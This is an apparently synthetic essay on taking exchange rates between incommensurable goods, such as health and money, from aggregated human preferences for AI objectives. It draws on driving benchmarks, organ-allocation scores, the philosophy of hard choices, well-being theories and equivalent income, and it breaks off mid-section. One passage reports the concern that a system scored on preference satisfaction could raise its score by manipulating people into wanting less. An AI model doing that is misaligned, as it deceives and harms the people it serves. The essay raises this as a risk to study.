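# Using Aggregated Preferences to Settle Tradeoffs Between Incommensurable Human Goods in AI Objectives

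## Health, money and the missing common measure

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue several goals that often conflict. A system that plans medical care may be able to improve a patient's health only by spending money that the patient could have used for something else. To choose, it needs an exchange rate between health and money. That rate can't be measured directly, because health and money have no common unit of value. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable. One proposal is to derive the rate from the preferences of the people the system affects, combined into a single objective, so that no designer has to declare how much health is objectively worth. How far this can work depends on what incommensurability is and on whether people's preferences are definite enough to supply a rate.

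### A driving score and a liver policy

Self-driving cars trade goods against each other. The philosopher Wang (2026) describes the standard practice in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. At every time step, the planning software scores each candidate trajectory by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and similar goals, then picks the one with the best score. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios.

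NAVSIM, a benchmark on which researchers compare driving planners, has a scoring formula of this kind. *PlanWAM* (2026), a paper on one such planner, gives the original version:

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

The first two factors stand for avoiding at-fault collisions (NC) and staying on the drivable surface (DAC). They multiply everything else, so a car that fails either one scores zero, however fast and smooth its trip. The terms in the fraction instead "allow compromise between the metrics" (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). Time to collision (TTC) starts at one and drops to zero if the car's projected path brings it too close to a crash with another vehicle (*DriveFuture*, 2026). Progress (EP) is the distance covered as a share of what a safe reference planner could have covered, and C stands for comfort.

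The weights determine that compromise. An uncomfortable ride loses two of the twelve points, which the car can make up by covering a further 40% of the possible distance. A comfortable, collision-free trajectory scores 7/12 if the car stands still at a safe distance from everyone. It also scores 7/12 if the car covers the full distance but passes dangerously close to another vehicle, so completing the whole trip counts exactly as much as avoiding a near miss.

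A later version of the benchmark has different rates, and *FlowR2A* (2026) lists the changes. Two comfort terms with a weight of 2 each replace the single one, so failing both now lowers the score as much as losing 80% of the possible progress. Driving in the correct direction, which previously had a weight of zero, is now a factor that multiplies the whole score. No one had discovered the true value of comfort between the two versions. Wang says of trajectory planning in general that the weights are pragmatic, and that no one presents them as a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

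Engineers call this procedure scalarization: reducing several objectives to one number, usually by a weighted sum, so that a system can maximize it.

The second system allocates livers from deceased donors in the United States. A liver can go to a patient nearby or to a sicker patient far away. Wider sharing evens out access between regions, but it lengthens transport, which costs money and puts the organ at risk. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven kinds of distribution rule. One of them ranks most candidates in the country by

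$$\text{score} = \text{MELD} - \lambda \cdot \text{distance}$$

where MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) is a measure of how sick the patient is, and distance runs from the donor's hospital to the patient's. With λ at zero, the sickest patient comes first wherever they live. If λ were 0.01 points per mile, a patient 500 miles away would have to be five points sicker to rank level with a patient at the donor's own hospital.

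So far this is scalarization again, but the researchers did not pick a λ. They simulated hundreds of settings on American records from 2010 and 2011, averaged 20 runs of each, and recorded deaths, transport distance and regional differences in how sick patients were when they got a transplant. Wang recounts that they then plotted the results as tradeoff curves and left the decision to the policy community.

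Such a curve shows the Pareto front, the set of options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Every option off the front is dominated, meaning that some alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Finding dominated options is useful and requires no theory of what a life or a mile is worth. The United States moved in February 2020 to a policy that offers livers within concentric circles around the donor's hospital, according to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*. *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation* models how patients respond to offers and concludes that this policy led to more refusals and a lower transplant benefit than its predecessor, with about the same geographic equity. If the model is right, the country adopted something close to a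 dominated option.

However, the method doesn't help policymakers choose among the options on the Pareto front. Suppose a one-dollar pill adds ten healthy years to a life. Taking the pill and keeping the dollar are both on the front, since one is better for health and the other for money. Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A weighted sum with all positive weights selects a single option on the front, but other weights would select a different one. Neither the front nor the weights themselves provide a reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

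American lung allocation shows how weights can become a matter of public dispute. Since March 2023, a weighted sum has ranked every candidate for a donated lung. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, who helped to design it, observe in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that its components measure "vastly different quantities in different units", among them expected survival with and without a transplant and the effort of moving the organ. They think the weights should ideally reflect the transplant community's shared value judgments. *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, a notice from HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the national transplant network, reports that new weights adopted by the network's board through emergency action took effect in May 2026. Efficient placement now counts for 15% of the score, up from 10%, and every other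 part was cut in proportion. The aim was to shorten the distances that lungs travel. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says that the network's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change, out of concern that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. Part of that dispute is factual, but even a perfect forecast of the deaths would not settle how many are acceptable in exchange for shorter journeys.

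### What the word covers

The Pythagoreans were the first to call things incommensurable, after noticing that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea from them to Aristotle, who thought some goods were too different to measure in a single unit such as money, though he hinted that money might do well enough for practical purposes. Chang defines two values as incommensurable if they cannot both be placed on the same cardinal scale.

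A cardinal scale measures how far apart things are, whereas an ordinal scale gives only their order. In a race, the finishing places are ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal. Some cardinal scales, such as length in feet, have a true zero, so ratios are meaningful and a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Others, such as the Fahrenheit scale, have an arbitrary zero, so differences are meaningful but ratios are not, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

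Goods can sometimes be ranked without a common unit. No unit measures both eyesight and money, yet losing a dollar is plainly better than going blind. Chang warns against concluding that two goods cannot be compared just because they have no common unit, and calls two options "incomparable" only if no positive relation of value holds between them. This means that neither is better, they are not equal, and no other relation ranks them.

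Many writers use "incommensurable" in different ways. Isaiah Berlin called values incommensurable when people could not fully realize them together, as with justice and mercy. Others use the term when any amount of one value outranks any amount of another, which is how the collision factor in the driving score works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* and Wang both apply it to options rather than values, when neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The simplest usage is to call *goods* incommensurable when they have no common unit, and a choice *hard* when neither option is better and the two are not equal. Health and money are then always incommensurable, but most choices between them, like the one about the pill, are easy.

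Chang argues that if no unit measures both lives and dollars, cost-benefit analysis cannot accurately measure what a workplace safety rule is worth. The government still has to adopt or reject the rule. A rate of exchange taken from people's preferences would record how much of one good they are willing to give up for another, and it could do so without measuring the value of either.

### Testing for a hard choice

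Philosophers distinguish a hard choice from a tie by making a small improvement to one option. Suppose a worker, Ana, has two job offers. Job H pays $50,000 a year and will leave her back healthy. Job M pays $70,000 and will give her chronic back pain. She knows both kinds of work well.

1. Ana compares H with M and prefers neither.
2. The second employer adds $500. Call the improved offer M+. Ana prefers M+ to M, since it is the same job with more pay.
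3. If H and M had been exactly equal for her, the extra $500 would have tipped the balance, and she would now prefer M+ to H.
4. She compares M+ with H and still prefers neither. So H and M were not equal.

Ana has a preferential gap between H and M, meaning she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a small bonus added to either option would make her prefer it. Someone who does not care which of two ten-dollar bills they get will take the one that comes with an extra penny.

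If "is better for Ana than" replaces "prefers" in each step, the same reasoning shows that the choice is hard. One conclusion is about Ana's attitudes and the other is about the value of the jobs, and one may be true without the other. The version about preferences is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a hint of it from Leonard Savage in 1954 and a full statement from R. Duncan Luce in 1958, which Luce credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz made the version about value well known with the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

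Suppose Ana would turn M down at $60,000, would take it at $90,000, and has no preference at most salaries in between. A healthy back is then worth between $10,000 and $40,000 a year to her. Her preferences give no basis for choosing a figure within that range, so an analyst who writes down $25,000 has made it up.

We can apply the same test to the driving score. The stationary car and the car with the near miss both scored 7/12. If the stationary car moves forward by 1% of the possible distance, its score rises to 7.05/12 and it beats the other car, so the tie was an exact equality. Any scalarized objective must give this result, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Wang concludes that a system designed to optimize cannot identify a hard choice. Switching to the Pareto front does not help, since H and M+ both lie on it whether Ana prefers one of them, is indifferent, or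 has a gap in her preferences.

### Completeness and transitivity

Ana's gap violates completeness, the assumption in decision theory that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Step 3 relied on a second assumption, transitivity, under which a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

When a person's preferences over a finite list of options satisfy both assumptions, an economist can represent them with a utility function, which gives each option a number such that the person prefers whichever has the higher one. The numbers are ordinal, so only their order matters, not the sizes of the gaps between them. If 1, 2 and 3 fit someone's preferences over three jobs, then 1, 10 and 1,000 fit just as well.

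That is enough to find one person's rate of exchange. If Ana were indifferent between H and a version of M that paid $72,000, a healthy back would be worth $22,000 a year to her, however we numbered her preferences. Weighing her gain against somebody else's loss also requires cardinal information about how much each of them gains or loses, and some way of putting two people on the same scale.

Some economists treat incomplete preferences as a form of bounded rationality, a shortcoming of people who have not thought or learned enough. Wang objects with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, the choice would still have been hard.

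### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about what the test detects. A minority, including Paul Forrester, think it detects ignorance. On this view, one of Ana's jobs is better for her, or the two are exactly equal, and she cannot tell which. The test's opening premise, that neither option is better, would then be false in most of the cases people cite. The usual reply is the case of Sartre's student, but it doesn't rule out ignorance, because he could have known all the consequences and still not known how much they mattered.

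On a second account, the options are incomparable, which is how Raz understood the lawyer and the clarinettist. This is the least hopeful account for anyone who wants to choose rationally, because there is no comparison to support either option.

Ruth Chang holds that such options are comparable, and she proposes a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. Her argument, which she gives for the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, also fits Ana's jobs. If the pay of job M is cut a dollar at a time, M eventually becomes clearly worse than H, and so comparable with it. Raising the pay again by one dollar is too small a change to make the two jobs incomparable, and so is each further dollar. M is therefore comparable with H at every salary, including those at which neither is better and they are not equal, so some fourth relation must hold there. Several philosophers reject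 the argument. It resembles the ancient puzzle in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, which is a reason for caution about its many small steps. Derek Parfit and James Griffin had earlier suggested an idea similar to parity, that a poet and a novelist competing for a prize might be only roughly equal.

John Broome attributes hard choices to vagueness. "Better" is a vague word, like "bald", so there are borderline cases in which it is neither true nor false that job M is better than job H. Broome argues that this leaves no room for a zone where M is definitely neither better than H, nor worse, nor equal to it. If such a zone had blurred edges, then as M's pay rose there would be salaries at which it is false that H is better and unclear whether M is. Broome also holds that if it is false that H is better, and not false that M is, then M is better. By that principle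 M would be clearly better at those salaries, so the zone could not have blurred edges. Since the edges of "better" surely are blurred, Broome concludes that there is no such zone. The principle is the weak point of this argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to it and advises caution about the conclusion. Other defenders of vagueness argue that their view is simpler, because everyone already accepts that words are vague and no new relation of value is needed.

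A system can take its rates from preferences without this debate being settled, since Ana's gap exists on all four accounts. The accounts disagree about whether there is a correct rate that her preferences have failed to reach. If the gap comes from ignorance, a correct rate exists, and better information or longer reflection might bring her closer to it. If it comes from parity, incomparability or vagueness, even unlimited fact-finding might not produce a single rate, and a system that needs one must get it from somewhere else.

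### Where a rate could come from

A good exchange rate between health and money depends partly on what makes a life go well. Theories of well-being fall into three families. Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

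A rate of exchange between health and money can likewise come from three places. The designer can choose it, as the makers of the driving benchmark chose 5, 5 and 2. An objective theory of the good can supply it, if the theory includes weights as well as a list, and the rate then holds for everyone whatever they want. Or it can come from the preferences of the people affected. American transplant policy has tried a version of this. For a planned liver score, OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the transplant community to join an exercise to help a committee rank the attributes of candidates, though HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) later announced a pause in new work on scores of this type. For the lung score, as Valapour and colleagues describe, OPTN ran several rounds of what it called revealed preference analysis, which produced weights of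 15% for biological obstacles to finding a match and 20% for patient access. The committee asked for further analysis of how different weights for medical urgency, survival after transplant and efficient placement would affect patients.

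## How preference and desire theories take weights from the person

The case for using people's preferences begins with something that objective theories of the good leave out. Those theories may look like the natural choice among the three possible sources of a rate, since some of their supporters count health among the things that make anyone's life better.

### The missing weights

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, also proposes six, but shares only friendship and achievement with Fletcher and adds health, knowledge, autonomy and aesthetic experience. Neither specifies how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, and Fletcher leaves open whether his six count equally. Money is on neither list,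 presumably because it is good only for what it buys. To set a rate between health and money, a list theorist would therefore have to weigh health against whatever the money could buy.

*A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) objects that objective lists give no obvious way to work out how important each item is, whereas a desire theorist can look at how strongly the person wants each thing. The same argument can be extended to a system that acts for the person.

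1. Goods such as health, knowledge and friendship compete, so anyone who wants to know which of two lives is better for a person needs to know how much each good counts.
2. An objective list settles which goods count and leaves open how much.
3. On a preference or desire theory, the person supplies the amounts, by ranking some situations above others or by wanting some things more strongly than others.
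4. So a preference or desire theorist has weights that no outsider had to choose.
5. A system acting on the person's behalf should therefore use those weights.

The second premise describes the literature fairly. In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021), who themselves favor using preferences, know of no ready-made theory of weights among writers on objective goods. People who build indices of well-being have to improvise. The United Nations' Human Development Index is essentially a weighted average. Other researchers use principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives weights from how the indicators vary together, but these patterns can't show how much health matters to anyone's life. The OECD's Better Life Index lets website visitors set the weights of eleven attributes, so the weights come from the visitor's preferences rather than those of the people whose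 lives the index compares.

The last step is less secure, because two different claims could support it. One is that preferences *constitute* a person's good, so a life is better for Ana because she prefers it. The other is that a system acting on her behalf can legitimately aim to satisfy her preferences. The first four steps give little support to the constitutive claim. A theory that provides weights is easier to use than one that doesn't, but ease of use isn't evidence that the theory is true.

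Either claim could also be true without the other. Mariqueo-Russell discusses Stephen Darwall's case of Sheila, who has a degenerative disease. Cheap medicine would cure it, but she prefers to give the money toward rebuilding a war-ravaged city. It is hard to believe that going without the medicine is better for her. Yet a system that manages her money should arguably send it to the city, so long as she understands what she is giving up. Here the target claim looks right and the constitutive claim wrong. With a sadist, the constitutive claim may be right and the target claim wrong. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports that some desire theorists insist that people with malicious desires are no worse off for having them, and add that we can still condemn the desires morally. On that view, cruelty can be good for the cruel person, but a system still shouldn't help with it.

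### Ranking lives and adding up desires

The third premise mentions two sources of weights, which can give different results. Heathwood explains that a desire theorist can judge a whole life by adding up the desires it fulfills, each counted by its strength, and subtracting the ones it frustrates. Or the theorist can ask which whole life the person most wants to lead.

Derek Parfit devised a case in which adding up desires by strength gives a different result from the person's own ranking of lives. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have a dose at hand. Suppose your wish not to live as an addict has a strength of 1,000 on some scale, and each morning's craving has a strength of 10. After 101 mornings, the satisfied cravings total 1,010 and outweigh that wish, although your ranking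 of the two lives has not changed. Parfit expected few people to accept the offer, and concluded that desires about one's life as a whole should decide. But many people have no such desires, and animals can't have them. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that truly appeal to a person, and excluding bare dispositions to go and get something. The addict's craving may be only such a disposition.

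Whether we add up desires or rank situations matters especially for health. Reichlin observes that people seldom notice their health while they have it and see its value clearly once they lose it. If we added up the desires Ana feels from day to day, the things she could buy with a higher salary might come up constantly and her back hardly ever. When she ranks two whole situations, one with back pain and one without, she has to think about losing her health. A ranking also needs less information because it is ordinal, while a sum needs a cardinal measure of how strong each desire is.

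### Deference and autonomy

Adler and Decancq describe a person's situation by a bundle of attributes, *a*, such as income, health and leisure, and write *R* for the person's preferences over such bundles. A well-being measure *w* assigns a number to each combination of the two. They call a measure preference-based if it satisfies what they name the Deference Principle:

$$w(a, R) \ge w(a^*, R) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad a \, R \, a^*$$

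Here $a \, R \, a^*$ means that the person likes *a* at least as much as *a\**. Ana turns job M down at $60,000, so a measure that follows the principle must score job H above M for her at that salary, whatever anyone else thinks a healthy back is worth. The principle fixes only the order of one person's scores, and the gaps between them depend on the method of measurement, such as equivalent income.

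The principle also assumes complete preferences. At $70,000, Ana neither prefers one of the two jobs nor is indifferent between them, so no measure can satisfy the principle for her.

Adler and Decancq defend the principle by appeal to autonomy. Suppose a policy would move Philippe from one bundle to another. He likes the first at least as much as the second, but a social planner scores the second higher. They argue that the planner has replaced Philippe's judgment about what makes his life go well with her own.

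This is a good reason for the planner not to impose the policy for Philippe's sake, but a weaker reason to think that his preference makes the first bundle good for him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out, a person could hold a highly elitist theory of what is good for people and also oppose all paternalistic interference. Such a person could think Philippe is mistaken and still leave him alone. Fletcher likewise denies that others may force something on you merely because it would be good for you. So the appeal to autonomy mostly supports the target claim.

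Deferring to people's preferences causes a problem when we compare people who want different things. It seems obvious that someone with more health and more money than another person is better off, but according to a result of Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy that Adler and Decancq cite, only measures that ignore preferences can guarantee this. To see why, suppose Ana prefers (80, 20) to (50, 50), where the first number is health out of 100 and the second is money in thousands of dollars. Ben cares more about money and prefers (49, 49) to (81, 21).

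- By deference to Ana, she is better off at (80, 20) than at (50, 50).
- Ana at (50, 50) is better off than Ben at (49, 49), because she has more of both goods.
- By deference to Ben, he is better off at (49, 49) than at (81, 21).
- Ben at (81, 21) is better off than Ana at (80, 20), because he has more of both goods.

Together, these statements imply that Ana at (80, 20) is better off than herself, which is impossible. Anyone who defers to both of them must therefore give up the idea that more of everything always means a better life.

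### Whether wanting something makes it good

So far, the weights have come from Ana's ranking. But perhaps she ranks the jobs this way because she recognizes something about the value of a healthy back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against all desire theories, drawing on Aristotle. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy their desire.

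If this is right, Ana's ranking is a judgment about how much a healthy back is worth, and she could be wrong. But she can only be wrong if there is an objective weight, and nobody has supplied one, so we are back to the question that list theorists couldn't answer.

Desire theorists such as Heathwood reply that friendship and knowledge could look like objective goods because nearly everyone wants them. If we imagine someone with no interest in either, it is at least as plausible that friendship and knowledge would not benefit that person. Peter Railton expressed the underlying idea when he wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage them.

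Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* separates two readings of the remark. On the stronger reading, a thing is good for people only if they value the thing itself. On the weaker one, they need only have some positive feeling in connection with it, which hedonists and list theorists can also accept. Either constraint can rule out a job that someone feels nothing about, but neither can determine how much the remaining goods count. So one of the most popular motives for tying a person's good to their attitudes doesn't directly support taking weights from those attitudes.

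On an intermediate view, Ana may want both a healthy back and a higher salary because each improves her life, while nothing about either settles how much of one is worth how much of the other. Her preferences would then respond to the goods and set the rate of exchange between them. Reichlin's account comes close to this. It holds that desires reveal which things are good without making them good, but that the list of goods has no fixed hierarchy and different people may give its items different priorities. A system could then use the list to find out what counts and ask the person how much each item counts. The phrase "desire theory" seems to me to fit this view less naturally, but it is the most defensible version of the argument, since it lets the person set the weights and doesn't need the constitutive claim.

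Another option is to treat preferences as evidence. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a tradition in economics that uses preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare. A proxy is trustworthy only while it is accurate. A system that followed Ana's preferences as evidence of her good would therefore have a reason to stop once it had better evidence, while a system that followed them out of respect for her autonomy would not.

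### Mistaken desires

In an example of Heathwood's, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The rates at which people would trade one good for another can rest on mistakes too. For example, a worker who has never had chronic pain may accept far too little money in exchange for it.

The usual response is to correct the preferences before counting them. A person's *actual* preferences are the ones they now have, errors included. Their *informed* preferences are those they would have if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts except those about what is good. *Laundered* preferences may be corrected further. Adler and Decancq mention removing inconsistencies and, in some versions, ethically unappealing content such as sadism. They take no position on exactly what to remove, which they describe as a normative question in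 its own right.

Correcting people's preferences for facts they lack need not bring in objective weights. If the worker asks for more money after we explain what the pain is like, the new price still comes from the worker's own preferences.

The problem is harder when the person never goes through the correction. James Griffin noted that a fully informed version of himself might love caviar, but that giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would do him no favor. The usual fix is to ask what his informed self would want for his actual self. But the informed self might despise his uncultivated counterpart and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual one, but, as Heathwood points out, this makes the definition circular, because it was supposed to explain what is good for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if something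 can benefit you even though you would want it only if you were informed, the theory amounts to an objective list, and hypothetical desires just show us what belongs on it. This is also a problem for the target claim, because a system that acts on Ana's predicted informed preferences is following a model of someone who doesn't exist, and Ana may have no way to check it.

Heathwood offers a reply that does not require correcting people's actual desires. Eating the pie fulfills one strong desire and is good in itself to that extent. But it also frustrates many later desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so it is bad for the person overall. This suggests that an AI system could forecast what each option will lead to and take the weights from the person's own desires.

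Requiring desires to be informed may not exclude trivial ones. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and in a later version she is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options. *The Elements of Well-Being* explains that a list theorist would think a life full of pleasure and satisfied desires may still be a poor one if it lacks goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. A desire theorist can answer that a truly informed person would not want to count grass. But Heathwood reports that some philosophers suspect those who answer this way of unconsciously removing desires for things that aren't worth getting. If so, their idea of an informed desire relies on objective judgments of worth.

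Even requiring consistency leaves some discretion. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has to give up at least one of these preferences, and logic doesn't determine which. The resulting ranking depends on which one they reverse, and the rate between health and money may too.

### Desires that adapt to deprivation

Suppose a man has had back pain for twenty years in a town without a doctor. He has stopped wanting treatment and says he would pay only a small sum for relief. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, follow Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum in holding that people's preferences adjust to what is available to them. A system that valued this man's relief at the sum he named would spend its money on something else, leaving him in the situation that produced the preference.

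He may know exactly what treatment would do for him, in which case his low price doesn't rest on a false belief and more information won't change it. A launderer who wants to set the preference aside then has to object to how it formed. But everyone forms preferences under limits, and not all adaptation is distortion. A person who goes deaf, for example, may learn that a deaf life can be much better than hearing people suppose.

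One way to tell the cases apart is to change the circumstances. We could let the man live near a clinic for a year and then ask him again. If he names a higher sum, it is still his own. A system that can't run this experiment could try to predict the result, though it might be wrong. The alternative is for somebody else to decide that he undervalues relief, and by how much. Unlike deleting a sadistic desire, raising the price he puts on his back requires choosing a number, which reintroduces objective weights.

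Adaptive preferences also weaken the case for the constitutive claim. Mariqueo-Russell, who defends desire theories, concedes that people with adaptive preferences may be alienated from the things that would make their lives better. If so, we shouldn't expect a person's good always to engage them, and Railton's remark is somewhat less convincing.

The target claim faces a different difficulty, because a system can change what people want. A system scored on how far it satisfies people's preferences can raise its score by getting them to want less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that systems which optimize for people's current preferences risk manipulating them. Preventing this would require distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of preference, and they think it is far from obvious how to do that. Even someone who fully accepts that preferences constitute a person's good has reason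 to worry about a target that the system can change.

### Desires about distant things

Parfit also imagined meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever knowing. A simple desire theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible.

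Desire theorists have tried to exclude desires of this kind:

- Mark Overvold would count a desire only if what the person wants can happen at a given time only if they exist at that time. This excludes the stranger. It also excludes a fan's desire for the team to win, which may matter to the fan as much as anything.
- Another proposal counts only fulfillments that enter the person's awareness. It implies that a spouse's affair does you no harm if you never find out and it never affects anything else you care about.
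- Others count only desires about one's own life, and Mariqueo-Russell doubts that anyone can draw that line. The desire "that I help you learn to ride a bike" is about me and about you.

Adler and Decancq's formula uses only preferences over bundles of attributes. The analyst chooses which attributes to describe before those preferences enter the formula, and so in effect writes a list without weights. Applied studies often describe just a few attributes, such as consumption and leisure.

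Laundering for remoteness therefore requires a judgment about which desires bear on a person's own life, but the person still sets the rate between the desires that remain. Remote desires are much less of a problem for the target claim, because people who ask an assistant to donate toward a stranger's treatment aren't asking whether it will improve their own lives. Still, the two claims can call for different rates. Sheila's own good seems to require a high weight on her medicine, whereas acting on her behalf may require the low weight she gives it herself.

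### Rough weights

List theorists can respond to the original complaint by denying that precise weights exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon thinks we are unlikely ever to have a theory of how to compare the elements of a good life, because so much depends on context. If there is no exact rate for trading health against friendship, a theory that supplied one would be wrong.

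Rough weights can still decide many cases. Suppose we could measure health and friendship in units, and a theorist is sure only that a unit of health counts for between one and three times as much as a unit of friendship. Whatever the exact weight, gaining one unit of health is then worse than gaining four units of friendship and better than gaining half a unit. Whether it is better than gaining two units of friendship depends on the weight, and the theorist can deny that any further fact settles the question.

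This is imprecise in the same way as Ana's preferences, which value a healthy back at somewhere between $10,000 and $40,000 a year, so preference theorists can't object to the imprecision. They still have one advantage, because we can find Ana's range by asking her, while it is unclear where the list theorist would get the one and the three. To test whether a good such as friendship belongs on the list at all, Fletcher imagines two people whose lives contain the same goods, except that one has more friendship, and asks whether they are equally well off. We could try varying the amounts to estimate weights as well, but the answers would look a lot like the preferences of whoever is doing the imagining.

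Rough weights may also be too imprecise for some of the choices institutions face. When the American transplant network raised the weight of efficient placement in its lung score from 10% to 15%, it changed who would get lungs first. I doubt any objective list is precise enough to rule out either figure.

### Preferences built from reasons

Much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, treats preferences as the starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the starting point, because people construct them. A preference only orders two options and doesn't include the reasons for that order, which involve richer concepts such as health, beauty and honesty.

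They propose a model of human decisions with three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Ana would first assess each job separately for its pay and for its effect on her back. She would then weigh these assessments against each other as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the context, and leave some options unranked. Finally, she would choose from the resulting incomplete ordering.

A system that records only Ana's ordering loses the information it would need to predict her preferences in a new situation. Suppose she wants a healthy back mainly so that she can lift her small son. Once he has grown up, she may be willing to risk her back for less money, but a system that had stored her rate without the reason would go on using the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, offers guidance on how to satisfy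 the preferences people have, but not on which preferences they ought to have.

If they are right, the constitutive claim is harder to defend. When Ana's preferences derive from her values and reasons, those values and reasons seem to better explain why something is good for her. The target claim is less affected. In the three-stage model, a rate between pay and health first appears at the second stage, when Ana weighs one against the other. Her separate values don't contain it, so a system that consulted only those values would have to do the weighing for her, which the appeal to autonomy was meant to prevent. Her preferences can settle the rate even though they rest on reasons, just as a court's verdict can settle a case.

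The objection is stronger against learning a rate in one setting and using it in another. Its seriousness depends partly on how stable people's tradeoffs are, which experiments have tested. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical objective for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. For an assistant that serves someone across many parts of life, they would align it with norms suited to its role instead of the person's preferences.

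## Equivalent income as a measure built from each person's own tradeoffs

One person's preferences can give a system a rate at which to trade that person's health for money, but they can't show whether the person is better or worse off than someone with a different rate. A system that decides whose treatment to pay for first needs that comparison too. It could apply one set of weights to everybody, but that would override anyone who weighs things differently. Economists have worked out a method that uses each person's own rates to place everyone's lives on a single scale. The most widely used version of the scale is equivalent income.

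### Reading a number off an indifference curve

Suppose we plot income against health, measured on a scale where 1 is full health. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of income and health that a person finds equally good. It slopes downward, since better health makes up for lower income. Its steepness at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, which is the rate at which the person could give up income for a little more health and consider themselves equally well off.

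To find a person's equivalent income, we start at their actual situation, follow the curve to a reference level of health, usually full health, and read off the income there. Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2024), in *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income*, define it by an equation:

$$(y, h) \; I \; (y^*, \tilde{h}), \qquad y^* = y - WTP(h \to \tilde{h})$$

Here *y* is actual income, *h* is actual health, *h̃* is the reference level of health, and *I* means that the person is indifferent between the two situations. *WTP* is willingness to pay, the most money the person would give up to reach the reference level. Equivalent income *y\** is therefore actual income minus what the person would pay to be healthy.

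Consider a woman named Ann and a man named Ben, who are equally ill. Suppose that equivalent income for both of them, with full health as the reference, is

$$y^* = y \times h^a$$

where the exponent *a* is larger for people who care more about health. Someone with an *a* of zero would pay nothing to get well.

| | Income | Health | *a* | Would pay for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
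| Ann | $30,000 | 0.8 | 1 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Ben | $26,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 | about $1,411 | about $24,589 |

With this formula, the marginal rate of substitution is *ay/h*. Ann would give up about $375 for an extra hundredth of a point of health, and Ben about $81.

The formula is convenient, but real preferences often don't fit it. Decancq and Nys (2018), in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, asked 2,260 Americans to choose between their own lives and hypothetical ones with different health and spending. For 71.9% of them, no curve of this shape was consistent with all their answers. Equivalent income doesn't depend on the formula, because we can follow a curve of any shape to the reference level.

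A person has an equivalent income only if their indifference curve reaches full health at an income of zero or more. A very sick person might prefer being healthy with no income to their present life, in which case they have no equivalent income. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, excludes this case by assuming that a life with no income is equally bad whatever else it contains, which is a strong assumption to make about severe illness.

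### Comparing two people

Adler and Decancq call a person's attributes and preferences together a history. They base comparisons between people on the Same History Principle, which says that two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. The principle also applies to gains. If a cure would help Stacey more than a pay raise would, and Thom has the same history as Stacey before and after the cure, then the cure would help Thom more than the raise would help Stacey.

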